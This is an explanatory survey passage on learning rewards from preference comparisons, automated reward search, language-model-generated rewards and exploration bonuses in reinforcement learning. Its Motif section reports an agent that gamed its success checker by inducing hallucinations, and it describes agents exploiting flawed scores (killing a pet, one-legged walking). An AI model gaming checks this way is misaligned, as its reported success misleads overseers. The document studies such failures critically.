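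Even unlimited comparisons may fit several reward functions equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that this is a problem only if the remaining candidates lead to different results in the intended use. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so adding 1 to every step in the example changes the totals to 6.0 and 4.5 but leaves the probability at 0.82. The added 1 is harmless if all episodes have the same length. But in the five-cell corridor it again keeps the agent away from cell 5, because pacing forever is worth 10 and walking straight there only 4.17 (with $\gamma = 0.9$). A designer who shows people only clips of equal length can't rule out this reward.

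The size of the differences in reward is also uncertain. If a person prefers the better of two clips 82% of the time, and errs in the way the formula assumes, the observer can infer a gap of 1.5. If the person never errs, the observer learns only the order of the clips. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 for a bad, a middling and a good clip then fit the answers as well as rewards of 0, 1 and 10. An agent choosing between a certain middling outcome and a coin toss between the other two would take the certain outcome under the first set of rewards, but the coin toss under the second. As with the Boltzmann learner, mistakes help the observer if they follow the assumed pattern.

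### Why the clips have to differ

Suppose the reward is a single feature times an unknown weight, whose true value is 1. If two clips differ by $d$ in that feature, and $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the better one, the answer provides $p(1-p)d^2$ of statistical information about the weight. This is 0.42 for $d = 2$ and 0.0025 for $d = 0.1$. One comparison between clearly different clips therefore provides about as much information as 170 comparisons between very similar clips.

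An untrained agent produces mostly clips that look alike, such as a robot twitching on the floor in slightly different ways. Exploration driven by an intrinsic reward can produce more varied clips, and it determines which behaviours people can be asked to compare. If the household robot never picks up the cup, its owner can't show how much they want it to by comparing its clips.

More preference labels help little if the paired clips never differ in some respect that matters. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Its bound on the value an agent loses depends on how much the paired clips differ along the combination of features in which they differ least.

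### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, built a complete method around this idea. It has five steps.

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback. Its intrinsic reward is $\log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$, where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has stored. The reward is −2.3 if that neighbour is at a distance of 0.1 and 0.7 if it is at a distance of 2, so the agent learns to spread its visits widely.
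2. The program selects pairs of clips and asks a teacher which clip in each pair is better. It can pick pairs at random, pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagree, or pairs for which the predicted preference is close to 50/50.
3. It fits the reward models to all the answers so far.
4. It recalculates the reward of every stored transition with the updated models. Without this step, the agent would learn from a mixture of rewards that successive versions of the models had assigned.
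5. The agent trains on the relabelled experience and collects more. The program then returns to step 2.

In most of the experiments, the teacher was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An earlier preference-based method, which had to discard old experience, did not match the version of itself trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

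Lee and colleagues measured how much each step contributed by removing some of them in one task, in which a four-legged robot learned to walk. Relabelling improved performance substantially. Adding the exploration stage made learning faster still and raised the final performance, which they attributed to the teacher seeing more diverse behaviour. In 2021 this was new evidence that curiosity could save human effort.

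The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because exploring also gives the agent a policy that already moves the robot about and a store of experience to learn from. The stored experience can't be the whole explanation, since exploration also helped the earlier method in two of the three tasks, but better starting policies might account for much of the gain. The experiment also doesn't test another of the paper's arguments, that people find random movements hard to judge, because its scripted teacher adds up true rewards and can therefore judge any clip perfectly.

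Lee and colleagues then acted as teachers themselves, for at most an hour per task. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged one to wave a front leg. The benchmark had no reward function for either behaviour. It had one for another task, but an agent trained on it achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons, the agent learned to use both legs.

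Researchers still use this kind of exploration stage. *LEMUR* (2026) includes it in a method for several teachers with different objectives, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to fill the agent's memory before testing the effect of unreliable answers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) warns that the agent may do undesirable things during this stage because it has had no feedback yet, and keeps the stage only because its experiments are simulated. *UBP2* (2026) has no separate stage and instead uses uncertainty to guide exploration while the agent learns from preferences.

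### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

A teacher who can judge only real clips can't warn a robot about a staircase until the robot has fallen down it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking about imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, starts with data from an agent that acts at random and trains a model $p$ of where episodes start and what each action does. It then constructs a clip $\tau$ that maximises

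$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The term $J$ measures how useful the clip would be as a question, and $\lambda$ determines how realistic the clip has to be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn, each for a different kind of clip:

- clips on which several reward models disagree;
- clips with a high predicted reward, so that the user can catch bad behaviour that the models rate as good;
- clips with a low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states;
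- clips unlike any the user has labelled.

The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing clips. The reward models learn to predict these categories, each of which has a fixed reward. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent plans its actions using the learned rewards and dynamics.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether this could teach an agent about danger in a two-dimensional navigation task. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from a trap. In the test, it started in the upper right, close to the trap. ReQueST learned to classify all the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected human judgements only on real clips didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

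This shows that the idea can work, but the task favoured it. Each state was just a pair of coordinates, so the program could place the agent anywhere on the map and ask about that position. Doing so required setting $\lambda$ to zero, which allowed positions the agent couldn't have reached in a real clip. Reddy and colleagues describe this part of the comparison as a sanity check, designed so that unrestricted questions would do best. In a car-racing game with images, the opposite setting, which made every clip follow the learned dynamics, gave the best results.

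With images, the questions are also limited by the model's training data. In a test on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the model that generated the questions was trained on all ten. A model trained without examples of falls would presumably have trouble generating a convincing image of one.

The method may therefore still be dangerous at the start, when the agent explores at random to collect data for the model. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may enter unsafe states during this phase. They argue that the data from one such phase can be used for many later tasks, and that records of past failures or safe demonstrations could replace random exploration. Their experiments used only simulated users, so it is also unclear how well real people would judge imagined clips.

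### Finding the task vector from comparisons

Comparisons can also specify the task for a behavioural foundation model. Yang and colleagues start from forward-backward representations, which provide a policy for every task vector $z$. They tested the obvious way to choose $z$, which is to fit a reward model to the comparisons and calculate $z$ from its predictions. On two tasks for a simulated two-legged walker, the predicted rewards clustered around the middle of the range, largely regardless of the true rewards. The agent scored much lower than one whose task vector came from the true rewards.

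They call this reward over-optimisation. A lack of information may be part of the cause. Their standard clips are 200 steps long, and only the clips' total rewards are compared, so a network can often fit a preference by scoring every step in the better clip slightly above average. Training then puts little pressure on it to identify the few steps that made the difference.

Their alternative, FB-PbRL, leaves out the separate reward network. If the reward is a weighted sum of the backward features, a clip's total depends only on the average of those features over the clip. With $b_1$ and $b_0$ for the two averages, and a suitable scale, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

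$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{z\cdot b_1}}{e^{z\cdot b_0} + e^{z\cdot b_1}}.$$

The program searches for the task vector $z$ that best fits the answers. The vector has only 50 or 100 numbers, and the problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The vector still implies a reward function, but a much simpler one than a network could represent.

Suppose the household robot's features are again "at the table" and "holding the cup", and the owner prefers a clip with averages $(0.5,\ 1)$ to one with averages $(1,\ 0)$. The vector $(0, 1)$ gives this answer a probability of 0.73, while $(1, 0)$ gives it only 0.38, so the search moves towards vectors that reward holding the cup.

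FB-PbRL can stop there or also adjust the representation and the policy to the task. Yang and colleagues tested both versions on data from agents that had explored with random network distillation, using 2,000 comparisons per task from a scripted teacher. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 over four tasks in each environment. The first column of scores is for the best of five earlier methods.

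| Environment | Best earlier method | Task vector only | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Point mass in a maze | 337 | 69 | 571 |

In the maze, the task vector alone was far worse than the best earlier method, and even the full version scored only 6 when the goal was in the bottom right room. The exploring agents started in the top left and rarely reached that room, so there was little data from it for learning the representation or for labelling.

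In a separate test, Yang and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, all drawn from 400 clips of 25 steps each. Reducing the number from 2,000 to 200 lowered FB-PbRL's performance on the quadruped by only about 10%, and it still did better than PSM, a competing method that received the true rewards of 10,000 transitions. On the walker, FB-PbRL fell slightly behind PSM when it had fewer than 500 comparisons.

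A fitted reward model can evidently still lead an agent to roughly the right behaviour, even when its rewards cluster in the middle. When Yang and colleagues used one to guide the further training, the agent scored 714 on the quadruped, compared with 847 for the full version of FB-PbRL.

### When the reward makes no difference

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, a good score after learning from comparisons often doesn't show that the learned reward is good. They took 17 standard datasets and replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the scores.

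| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed-quality data | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The trivial rewards worked about as well as the true one on the first three datasets, but not on the maze. Shin and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement was lost without the true reward, and the loss reached their 20% threshold on only five of the 17 datasets. On the other twelve, a method could appear to succeed without learning anything from its labels.

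This happens because algorithms that learn from fixed data stay close to the recorded actions to avoid untested ones. Advantage-weighted regression, the algorithm used for the table, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to better results than expected. If all rewards are zero, every action has the same weight and the agent imitates the data, which is a good strategy if an expert produced them. With a constant reward other than zero, differences in episode length can also reveal information about the goal, as they do in the corridor.

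Besides imitation, algorithms that penalise unfamiliar situations can also produce good behaviour from a wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on zero, random and even reversed rewards, and often got better policies than the ones that had collected the data. The penalty leads the agent to stay where it has data for as long as possible. If the recordings stop whenever a robot falls, the agent must keep the robot upright to stay within the data. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, much as random rewards serve as a control for language models. They also found that the result depends more on the reward when the data are broader. Varied exploration data are therefore a better test of reward learning, but they also make a wrong reward more likely to produce a bad policy.

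Shin and colleagues also give more convincing evidence. They used recordings of random movements to teach a cart with a swinging pole to spin the pole clockwise in one case and anticlockwise in the other. The pole spun the chosen way for 128 of 200 steps in the first case and 190 in the second, compared with about 72 in the recordings. A trivial reward would have led to the same behaviour both times, so the difference must have come from the comparisons. In a pilot study, six people each taught an agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although the recordings contained no complete circuit.

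Yang and colleagues partly meet this standard. They chose exploration data to avoid the problem that Li and colleagues describe, and their cheetah learned to walk both forwards and backwards from the same data, scoring 920 and 983. No single policy could do well at both. However, they report no control with zero or random rewards. The nearest equivalent is a version that gives the comparisons no weight in training, which did worse on the two tasks they tried. A proper control would be especially useful for the quadruped standing task, where an earlier method already scored 918.

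Their tests with human labels are much less convincing. In one task, a simulated hand had to turn a pen, and people made 100 comparisons between clips for each of two datasets. These labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time for one dataset and 55% for the other, possibly because the people judged the clips by a different standard. The agents still scored 70 and 89, close to or better than the strongest competitor. They could probably have learned to turn the pen without the comparisons, because one dataset consisted of human demonstrations, the other came from a policy trained to imitate, and Yang and colleagues also rewarded the agent for copying the recorded actions in this task.

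## Searching for a reward function when there is no score

People who compare clips give information about the goal one answer at a time. A designer who already has a criterion for good behaviour can instead use a program to search for a reward function. The program trains agents on many candidate reward functions and keeps the one whose agent does best by that criterion. In an environment without a score, the designer needs some other criterion.

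### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues gave this search a formal definition. Let $A(r)$ be an agent that learns from the reward function $r$, and let $E$ be an environment drawn from some distribution. The agent's whole life in that environment produces a history $h$, and a fitness function $F$ gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

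To evaluate one candidate, the program samples an environment, lets a new agent learn there for a full lifetime, and records the fitness. It repeats this in many environments and averages the results. The candidates include a reward equal to fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than that reward.

It can do much better, as an experiment with a simulated bird shows. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm is hidden at the end of one of them. The bird can't see the worm until they are in the same cell. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

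Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The table gives averages over 200 sampled environments.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion itself | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
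| No reward (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It plans with a learned model that treats its current observation as a complete description of the situation, even though where the worm can be depends on where the bird has already looked. The model predicts food in places where the bird found some before, so the bird gets stuck. With the best reward function, an action that the bird last took 100 steps ago gives a reward of 0.98, while eating adds only 0.147. The bird therefore keeps moving through the corridors and eats what it finds.

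The best reward differs from the criterion because it compensates for a weakness of the agent. A bird that remembered where it had looked and had enough time to learn could do well with the criterion alone as its reward. Potential-based shaping wouldn't have helped the bird here, because shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the problem was the policy that looked optimal to the bird.

A short life is another such weakness. In a second experiment, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a room with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 in other situations. The agent therefore practised opening boxes for the 10,000 steps when they were empty, and was ready when the food arrived. The program had chosen this reward by counting the food eaten later, although the agent's behaviour in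 the first half would have looked like play without a goal.

### Making the search practical

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions for the room with the boxes, but this kind of search is infeasible for neural networks with thousands of parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) uses gradients instead of trial and error. Its agent has a policy with parameters $\theta$ and an intrinsic reward with parameters $\eta$, and it alternates between two updates.

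1. It adjusts the policy to increase the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, which gives new parameters $\theta'$.
2. It adjusts the intrinsic reward to increase the extrinsic return $J^{\text{ex}}$ alone, using the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \; \nabla_\eta \theta'.$$

The first factor measures whether a given change to the last policy update would have increased the extrinsic return. The second measures how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed that update.

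Agents with a learned intrinsic reward outscored ordinary agents in each of 15 Atari games, by more than 10% of the human-normalised scale in nine of them. For each game, Zheng and colleagues reported the best result from a search over two settings, while the ordinary agent kept its standard ones, so selection may explain some of the smaller gains. They did no such tuning for five simulated robots, which received their extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of the robots and made the four-legged Ant perform worse.

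They also trained the robots' policies on the learned reward alone. This worked about as well as the combined reward on three of the five robots, and better on a fourth. These policies received no extrinsic reward directly, but the network that produced their reward was trained to increase the extrinsic reward. *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) compares this arrangement to tuning an ordinary machine-learning model. The intrinsic reward corresponds to the training loss, and the extrinsic reward to the validation loss, which the engineer uses to judge the result.

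In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to many lifetimes. Every lifetime starts with a new random policy and a new task, and only the reward function carries over. The reward function is a network with a memory that takes as input the agent's whole history, including the extrinsic rewards so far. It is trained to maximise the extrinsic reward the agent collects over the lifetime.

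In one grid world, a hidden goal stayed in the same place for the 200 episodes of a lifetime but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged new agents to explore unvisited places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it in later episodes. A count-based bonus kept drawing agents away after they had found it. Another world had three objects whose values changed each lifetime: A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C and then keep returning to the better one, but it discouraged them from visiting B, although B's value was uncertain too. A novelty bonus can't make this distinction because it contains no information about which uncertain objects might be valuable.

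The network got that information from the extrinsic rewards of earlier lifetimes. It also needs extrinsic rewards in each new lifetime to detect whether the agent has found the goal. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) reduce this second requirement in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*. They treat the reward function as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives, and train it by ordinary reinforcement learning, which avoids differentiating through the policy updates. During this training, it learns to maximise detailed, hand-designed rewards for a simulated robot arm. Afterwards, it receives only a signal of success or failure. On new variations of a familiar task, arms trained on its rewards for 4,000 steps succeeded more often than arms trained on the hand-designed ones.

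### When the criterion is missing

All these methods start from a known extrinsic criterion and produce an intrinsic reward that helps an agent satisfy it. An unscored environment poses the reverse problem, because the search has nothing to maximise without $F$.

Choosing the reward function that gives its own agent the highest return doesn't work either. If rewards were capped at 1 per step, the program would choose a function that gives 1 at every step, because the agent earns that reward whatever it does.

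When there is no score, researchers have tried using a language model to judge what happens in the environment or to write the reward function. They have also tried letting the agent develop preferences from its own experience.

### A language model's judgement of events

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to reward agents in NetHack, a difficult game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. NetHack describes many events in short text messages, such as "The door opens."

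1. The researchers collect messages from recorded games. They took 100 episodes from every 100 million steps of an agent's training, and repeated this for ten training runs of a billion steps.
2. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads two messages at a time and chooses the better one or neither.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, as it would from human comparisons.
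4. The program sets every reward below the median to zero and divides the rest by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second opening of a door therefore pays an eighth as much as the first.
5. A new agent trains on this reward, alone or together with the game's own.

An agent trained on the language model's reward alone scored higher in the game than one trained on the score itself, and training on both worked better still. Agents trained on both rewards also made progress on reaching the third and fourth levels of the dungeon, while agents trained on only the sparse extrinsic reward, with or without random network distillation, never succeeded. The model's judgements mattered, since a control that gave the same reward for every message wasn't competitive.

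Part of the advantage comes from anticipation. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching somewhere new, while the language model also favours events that usually lead somewhere new, such as finding a hidden door. Its reasoning was not always sound. For example, it preferred a message about a staircase to one about solid stone because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, even though the message said the staircase went up.

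Klissarov and colleagues call this reward intrinsic, but it contains a lot of information about the task. Their usual prompt mentioned scoring points, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. When they removed these hints, the agent still performed well, though not as well as before. The goal then came from what the language model had learned about NetHack in training. Llama 2 could describe the aim of the game in detail, whereas an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, mistook it for a first-person shooter. In an environment that nobody has written about, a language model would have to work out the purpose from general knowledge. The models that now solve ARC-AGI-3 puzzles would presumably do this much better than Llama 2, but those puzzles have a purpose to find.

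The recorded games contained no rewards or actions, but the agents that played them were training to maximise the score, so the score influenced which events the language model saw. An agent driven by curiosity alone might have produced a less useful set of messages.

The person who writes the prompt can also state a goal in it. Compared with the prompt without hints, adding one sentence in favour of gold led to 106% more gold, one in favour of combat to 150% more kills, and one in favour of going down to 17% more descents. As a side effect, the sentence about combat produced a reward function that rewarded attacks on the player's own pet, which the model's judgements had discouraged under the usual prompt. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time because doing so earned them points, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the language model's reward.

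### Hallucinating the goal

In the most striking failure, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the language model's reward and the task's own reward together, it succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It waited for a particular monster, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Other monsters then appeared to it in random shapes, and if one looked like the oracle, the program that checked for success marked the task complete.

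Agents trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick, and the language model's reward does not specifically favour it. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to unwanted behaviour together. More specifically, the task reward had a flaw from the start, and the language model's reward kept the agent alive long enough to exploit it. An agent that explores better therefore needs a more carefully written extrinsic reward.

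They repaired the task by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. With the combined reward, some agents still reached the real oracle, though at a lower rate than before. Rewording the original prompt without changing its meaning also made the agent go down the dungeon as intended. This remedy is less reassuring because a designer can't tell which of two equivalent wordings will lead to cheating without watching the trained agent.

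### Reward functions written as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write the reward function as a program. This automates work that engineers usually do by trial and error. In a survey the paper cites, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the environment's variables. It writes 16 different reward functions.
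2. An agent trains on each function that runs without errors, and a fitness function $F$ scores the result.
3. The program reports back to GPT-4 on the best of the 16, with the values of $F$ and of each part of the reward at several points in training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that function, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, for a total of 400 candidate reward functions. Writing 16 at once makes it likely that at least one will run. If each has a 70% chance of failing to run, the chance that all 16 fail is only 0.3%. The report in step 3 matters because $F$ is often uninformative. If every robot hand drops its object, all 16 candidates score zero, but the report can still show that a penalty for fast rotation never changed during training, or that one term was so large that the others had little effect.

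The rewards from this search matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of simulated robot. The average improvement was 52%, normalised to the human result. The search's rewards did worse on five of the 20 two-handed tasks. By training in stages, Ma and colleagues also got a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly between its fingers, which hand-written rewards had not achieved.

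The people who built the benchmarks set the goal in these experiments. Ma and colleagues use Singh and colleagues' definition of reward design, which includes a ground-truth score $F$ that the program can consult for every trained agent. On the two-handed tasks, $F$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The search turns this sparse reward into one that is easier to learn from, but it can't start without a test for success.

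A variant that uses a person's written comments comes closer to handling an environment with no score. The person watches the trained agent and describes what should change, and GPT-4 revises the reward to match. The comments replace $F$, so the goal comes from a person, as it does when people compare clips.

### Rewards fitted to one learner

A search that evaluates rewards by training agents will favour rewards that suit those agents. Singh and colleagues intend this in their framework. The bird is rewarded for neglected actions because it plans badly, and a better planner might waste time pursuing that reward. Fitting the reward to the agent is a drawback for a designer who wants a lasting statement of the goal, because the reward mixes the goal with corrections for a particular learner's faults.

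Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the same reward can perform very differently with another learning algorithm, or even with other settings of the same one. They therefore give GPT-4 detailed reports on how training went, so that it can adapt the reward to the algorithm. This makes the reward more effective but probably also ties it more closely to that algorithm. They trained the final agents only with PPO, using settings that others had tuned for the human-written rewards. That made the comparison a demanding test of GPT-4's rewards, but it doesn't show whether they would help a different algorithm.

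There is some evidence that learned rewards can transfer. Zheng and colleagues learned reward functions over many lifetimes with one type of algorithm, then gave them to agents that used Q-learning, which works quite differently. The rewards were still useful. They also helped agents whose controls were reversed and agents that could move diagonally, because the rewards depend on changes in the agent's situation, whichever action causes them. Agents with reversed controls did poorly when they were given a learned policy directly. These tests took place in small grid worlds, where the learners had few weaknesses that a reward could compensate for. A similar test with robots would train a second algorithm on the finished reward and score the result with the original $F$.

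### Preferences formed from experience

The remaining approach uses no outside judge. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021), an agent first learns a model of its environment and then develops preferences about what to observe. It starts with a count of 1 for every category of observation, and after each episode it adds to the count of each category it encountered. When it plans, it values information about the environment and also values each outcome by the logarithm of that outcome's share of the total count.

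Suppose an agent can see grey, red or green, and starts with a count of 1 for each. In one episode, it sees grey eight times and red and green once each. If each sighting adds 1, the counts become 9, 2 and 2, and the shares become 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. Grey is now worth $\log(9/2) \approx 1.5$ more than red or green. The agent will look for grey, see more of it, and prefer it even more.

This is roughly what happened in a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to one often stayed there. The room supplied a number for each tile, 1 for red and 2 for green, but the agents treated it as one more observation and had no reason to prefer the larger number.

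On a flat grid of frozen tiles, agents settled into a small area if the map never changed. They explored most when it changed every 20 steps, since no place stayed familiar for long. When it changed at every step, they again behaved repetitively, heading for one of two locations whatever the map looked like. This at least kept them from seeking out random change, a behaviour that traps some curious agents.

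The agent preferred grey walls because it happened to see them often and the researchers had decided that familiar things should be attractive, not because anyone chose grey walls as a goal. Sajid and colleagues accept that without an extrinsic reward, a designer loses the only clear way to control what the agent does. They advise against using the method where such control matters, for example in autonomous vehicles.

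Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, starts from a different rule. The agent predicts its next observation and tracks the size of its prediction errors, $n_1, \dots, n_K$, over the $K$ steps after an action. Let $d = n_1 - n_K$ be the amount by which the error has shrunk by the end, and let $\bar n$ be the average of all the errors after the first. A fixed formula converts these two numbers into a value:

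$$C = 1.35\,d - 0.38\,\bar n - 0.75\,\max(-d,\, 0).$$

The value is 0.95 if the errors shrink from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.2, and −1.97 if they grow from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.0. The agent subtracts the value of doing nothing in the same situation, trains a network to predict the difference, and uses the network's output as its reward. It therefore learns to favour actions after which the world becomes predictable again.

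Li tested the method on two standard tasks with their rewards hidden. In CartPole, where the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, the method averaged 243, compared with 81 for an agent rewarded for prediction error and 62 for one using random network distillation. In Taxi, where the agent has to pick up and deliver a passenger, it succeeded 99.9% of the time.

These are strong results for an agent without a task reward, but in both tasks the agent can learn a lot from how episodes end. A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, and the hidden score is the number of steps until then, so a constant reward of +1 per step would reproduce it exactly. A Taxi episode ends on delivery, so a constant −1 per step would favour fast deliveries. Li withheld the rewards but still signalled when an episode had ended. The agent could also use facts decoded from its observations, which in Taxi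 include the passenger's location and destination. Li tested a zero reward, and constant positive and negative rewards would also be informative controls.

In a third task, which Li designed, taking medicine raises pain by the same amount whether it cures or poisons the agent, and a visual pattern shows which will happen. The agent chose the best action 97.9% of the time, while an agent that tried to reduce its immediate errors always took an anaesthetic with harmful later effects. This result shows that the method can learn delayed consequences that depend on context. It is weaker evidence that the agent found the right goal. An agent given the formula's exact values scored 100%, so "best" apparently means best according to the formula.

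Li claims only that the agent learns without a reward from the environment, and says that it still has an evaluator inside it. Changing the numbers in the formula while keeping its direction left the top-ranked action the same in about 92% to 94% of cases. Reversing the direction, so that lasting disruption counted as good and recovery as bad, changed the top-ranked action in every case. The agent could not have learned from experience which direction was right, because both versions of the formula use the same prediction errors. Li chose the direction in advance, based on theories in which living things try to keep their surroundings predictable and their bodies stable.

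## Moving an agent from curiosity to a specified goal

A good extrinsic reward is of little use if the agent never receives it, which can easily happen when the reward is sparse. An intrinsic reward can help the agent reach its first success, but it also gives the agent a second objective, which may conflict with the extrinsic one.

### What a bonus adds

The clearest success comes from the nine-room maze to which Burda and colleagues later added a noisy television. Without the television, agents that received a bonus for prediction error as well as the reward in the last room usually learned to reach that room every time, whereas agents without the bonus never found it. The bonus led the agents through enough of the maze to find the reward, and they could then learn from the reward itself.

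Burda and colleagues also tested the bonus on five Atari games with sparse rewards. They gave the game's reward a weight of 1 and the bonus a weight of 0.01, without tuning. The bonus raised the score in four games. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

Exploration bonuses look less useful when tested on more games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added popular bonuses to Rainbow, a standard Atari algorithm, and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random on a small share of its steps. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful gain across a wider set of games that are hard to explore. The methods that did best in Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy in easy games, even after tuning. Ali Taïga and colleagues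 suspect that much of the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge came from changes in network architecture.

A later comparison on 61 Atari games supports the same conclusion. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) estimated that an agent with a random-network-distillation bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring an agent without one. The bonus helped a great deal in some games and hurt in others.

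Part of this difference seems to depend on what the agent already learns from the extrinsic reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) used a grid that the agent has to cross along an invisible path. A wrong step resets the agent's position but not the path, so the agent can succeed by remembering which squares were safe. The table gives success rates in per cent for RetNet, a network with memory. E3B gives a bonus at every step for observations unlike earlier ones in the episode, while NovelD can give one only on the first visit to a place.

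| Extrinsic reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 16 | 56 | 53 |
| Success, with a small cost for steps off the path | 0 | 55 | 57 |
| Success, with a small reward for re-entering known squares | 7 | 55 | 53 |
| Success, with a reward for each step of progress | 75 | 61 | 78 |

A bonus still helped with some kinds of frequent reward. Rewarding the agent for returning to known squares made it less successful, and adding either bonus reversed this. Without a bonus, a small penalty for wrong steps stopped the agent from succeeding at all, even though the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. However, when rewards for progress taught the agent exactly what it had to remember, E3B hindered it. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) also found that standard curiosity bonuses can hinder learning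 when the extrinsic reward is dense.

The agent also has to be able to use what it finds. When the agent was rewarded only for success, adding the E3B bonus reduced the success rate of a network without memory from 6% to almost zero. Neither bonus made a substantial difference in another task, where the agent had to repeat a sequence of symbols in reverse and its actions couldn't change what it saw.

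### When novelty is worth more than the goal

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and an agent has two options. It can stay beside a source of novelty that never fades and pays 0.02 per step, or it can head for a goal that pays 1 after ten steps and ends the episode. Staying is worth

$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.99} = 2,$$

while the goal is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. An agent that learns perfectly will therefore never go to the goal. More training would only make it more certain to stay.

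The conflict disappears if the novelty wears off quickly enough. A count bonus of $0.02/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th step is worth about 0.33 in total, so the agent leaves for the goal. Multiplying the lasting bonus by any number below 0.45 would also work, but to calculate that limit the designer would need to know how far away the goal was and how long the novelty would last.

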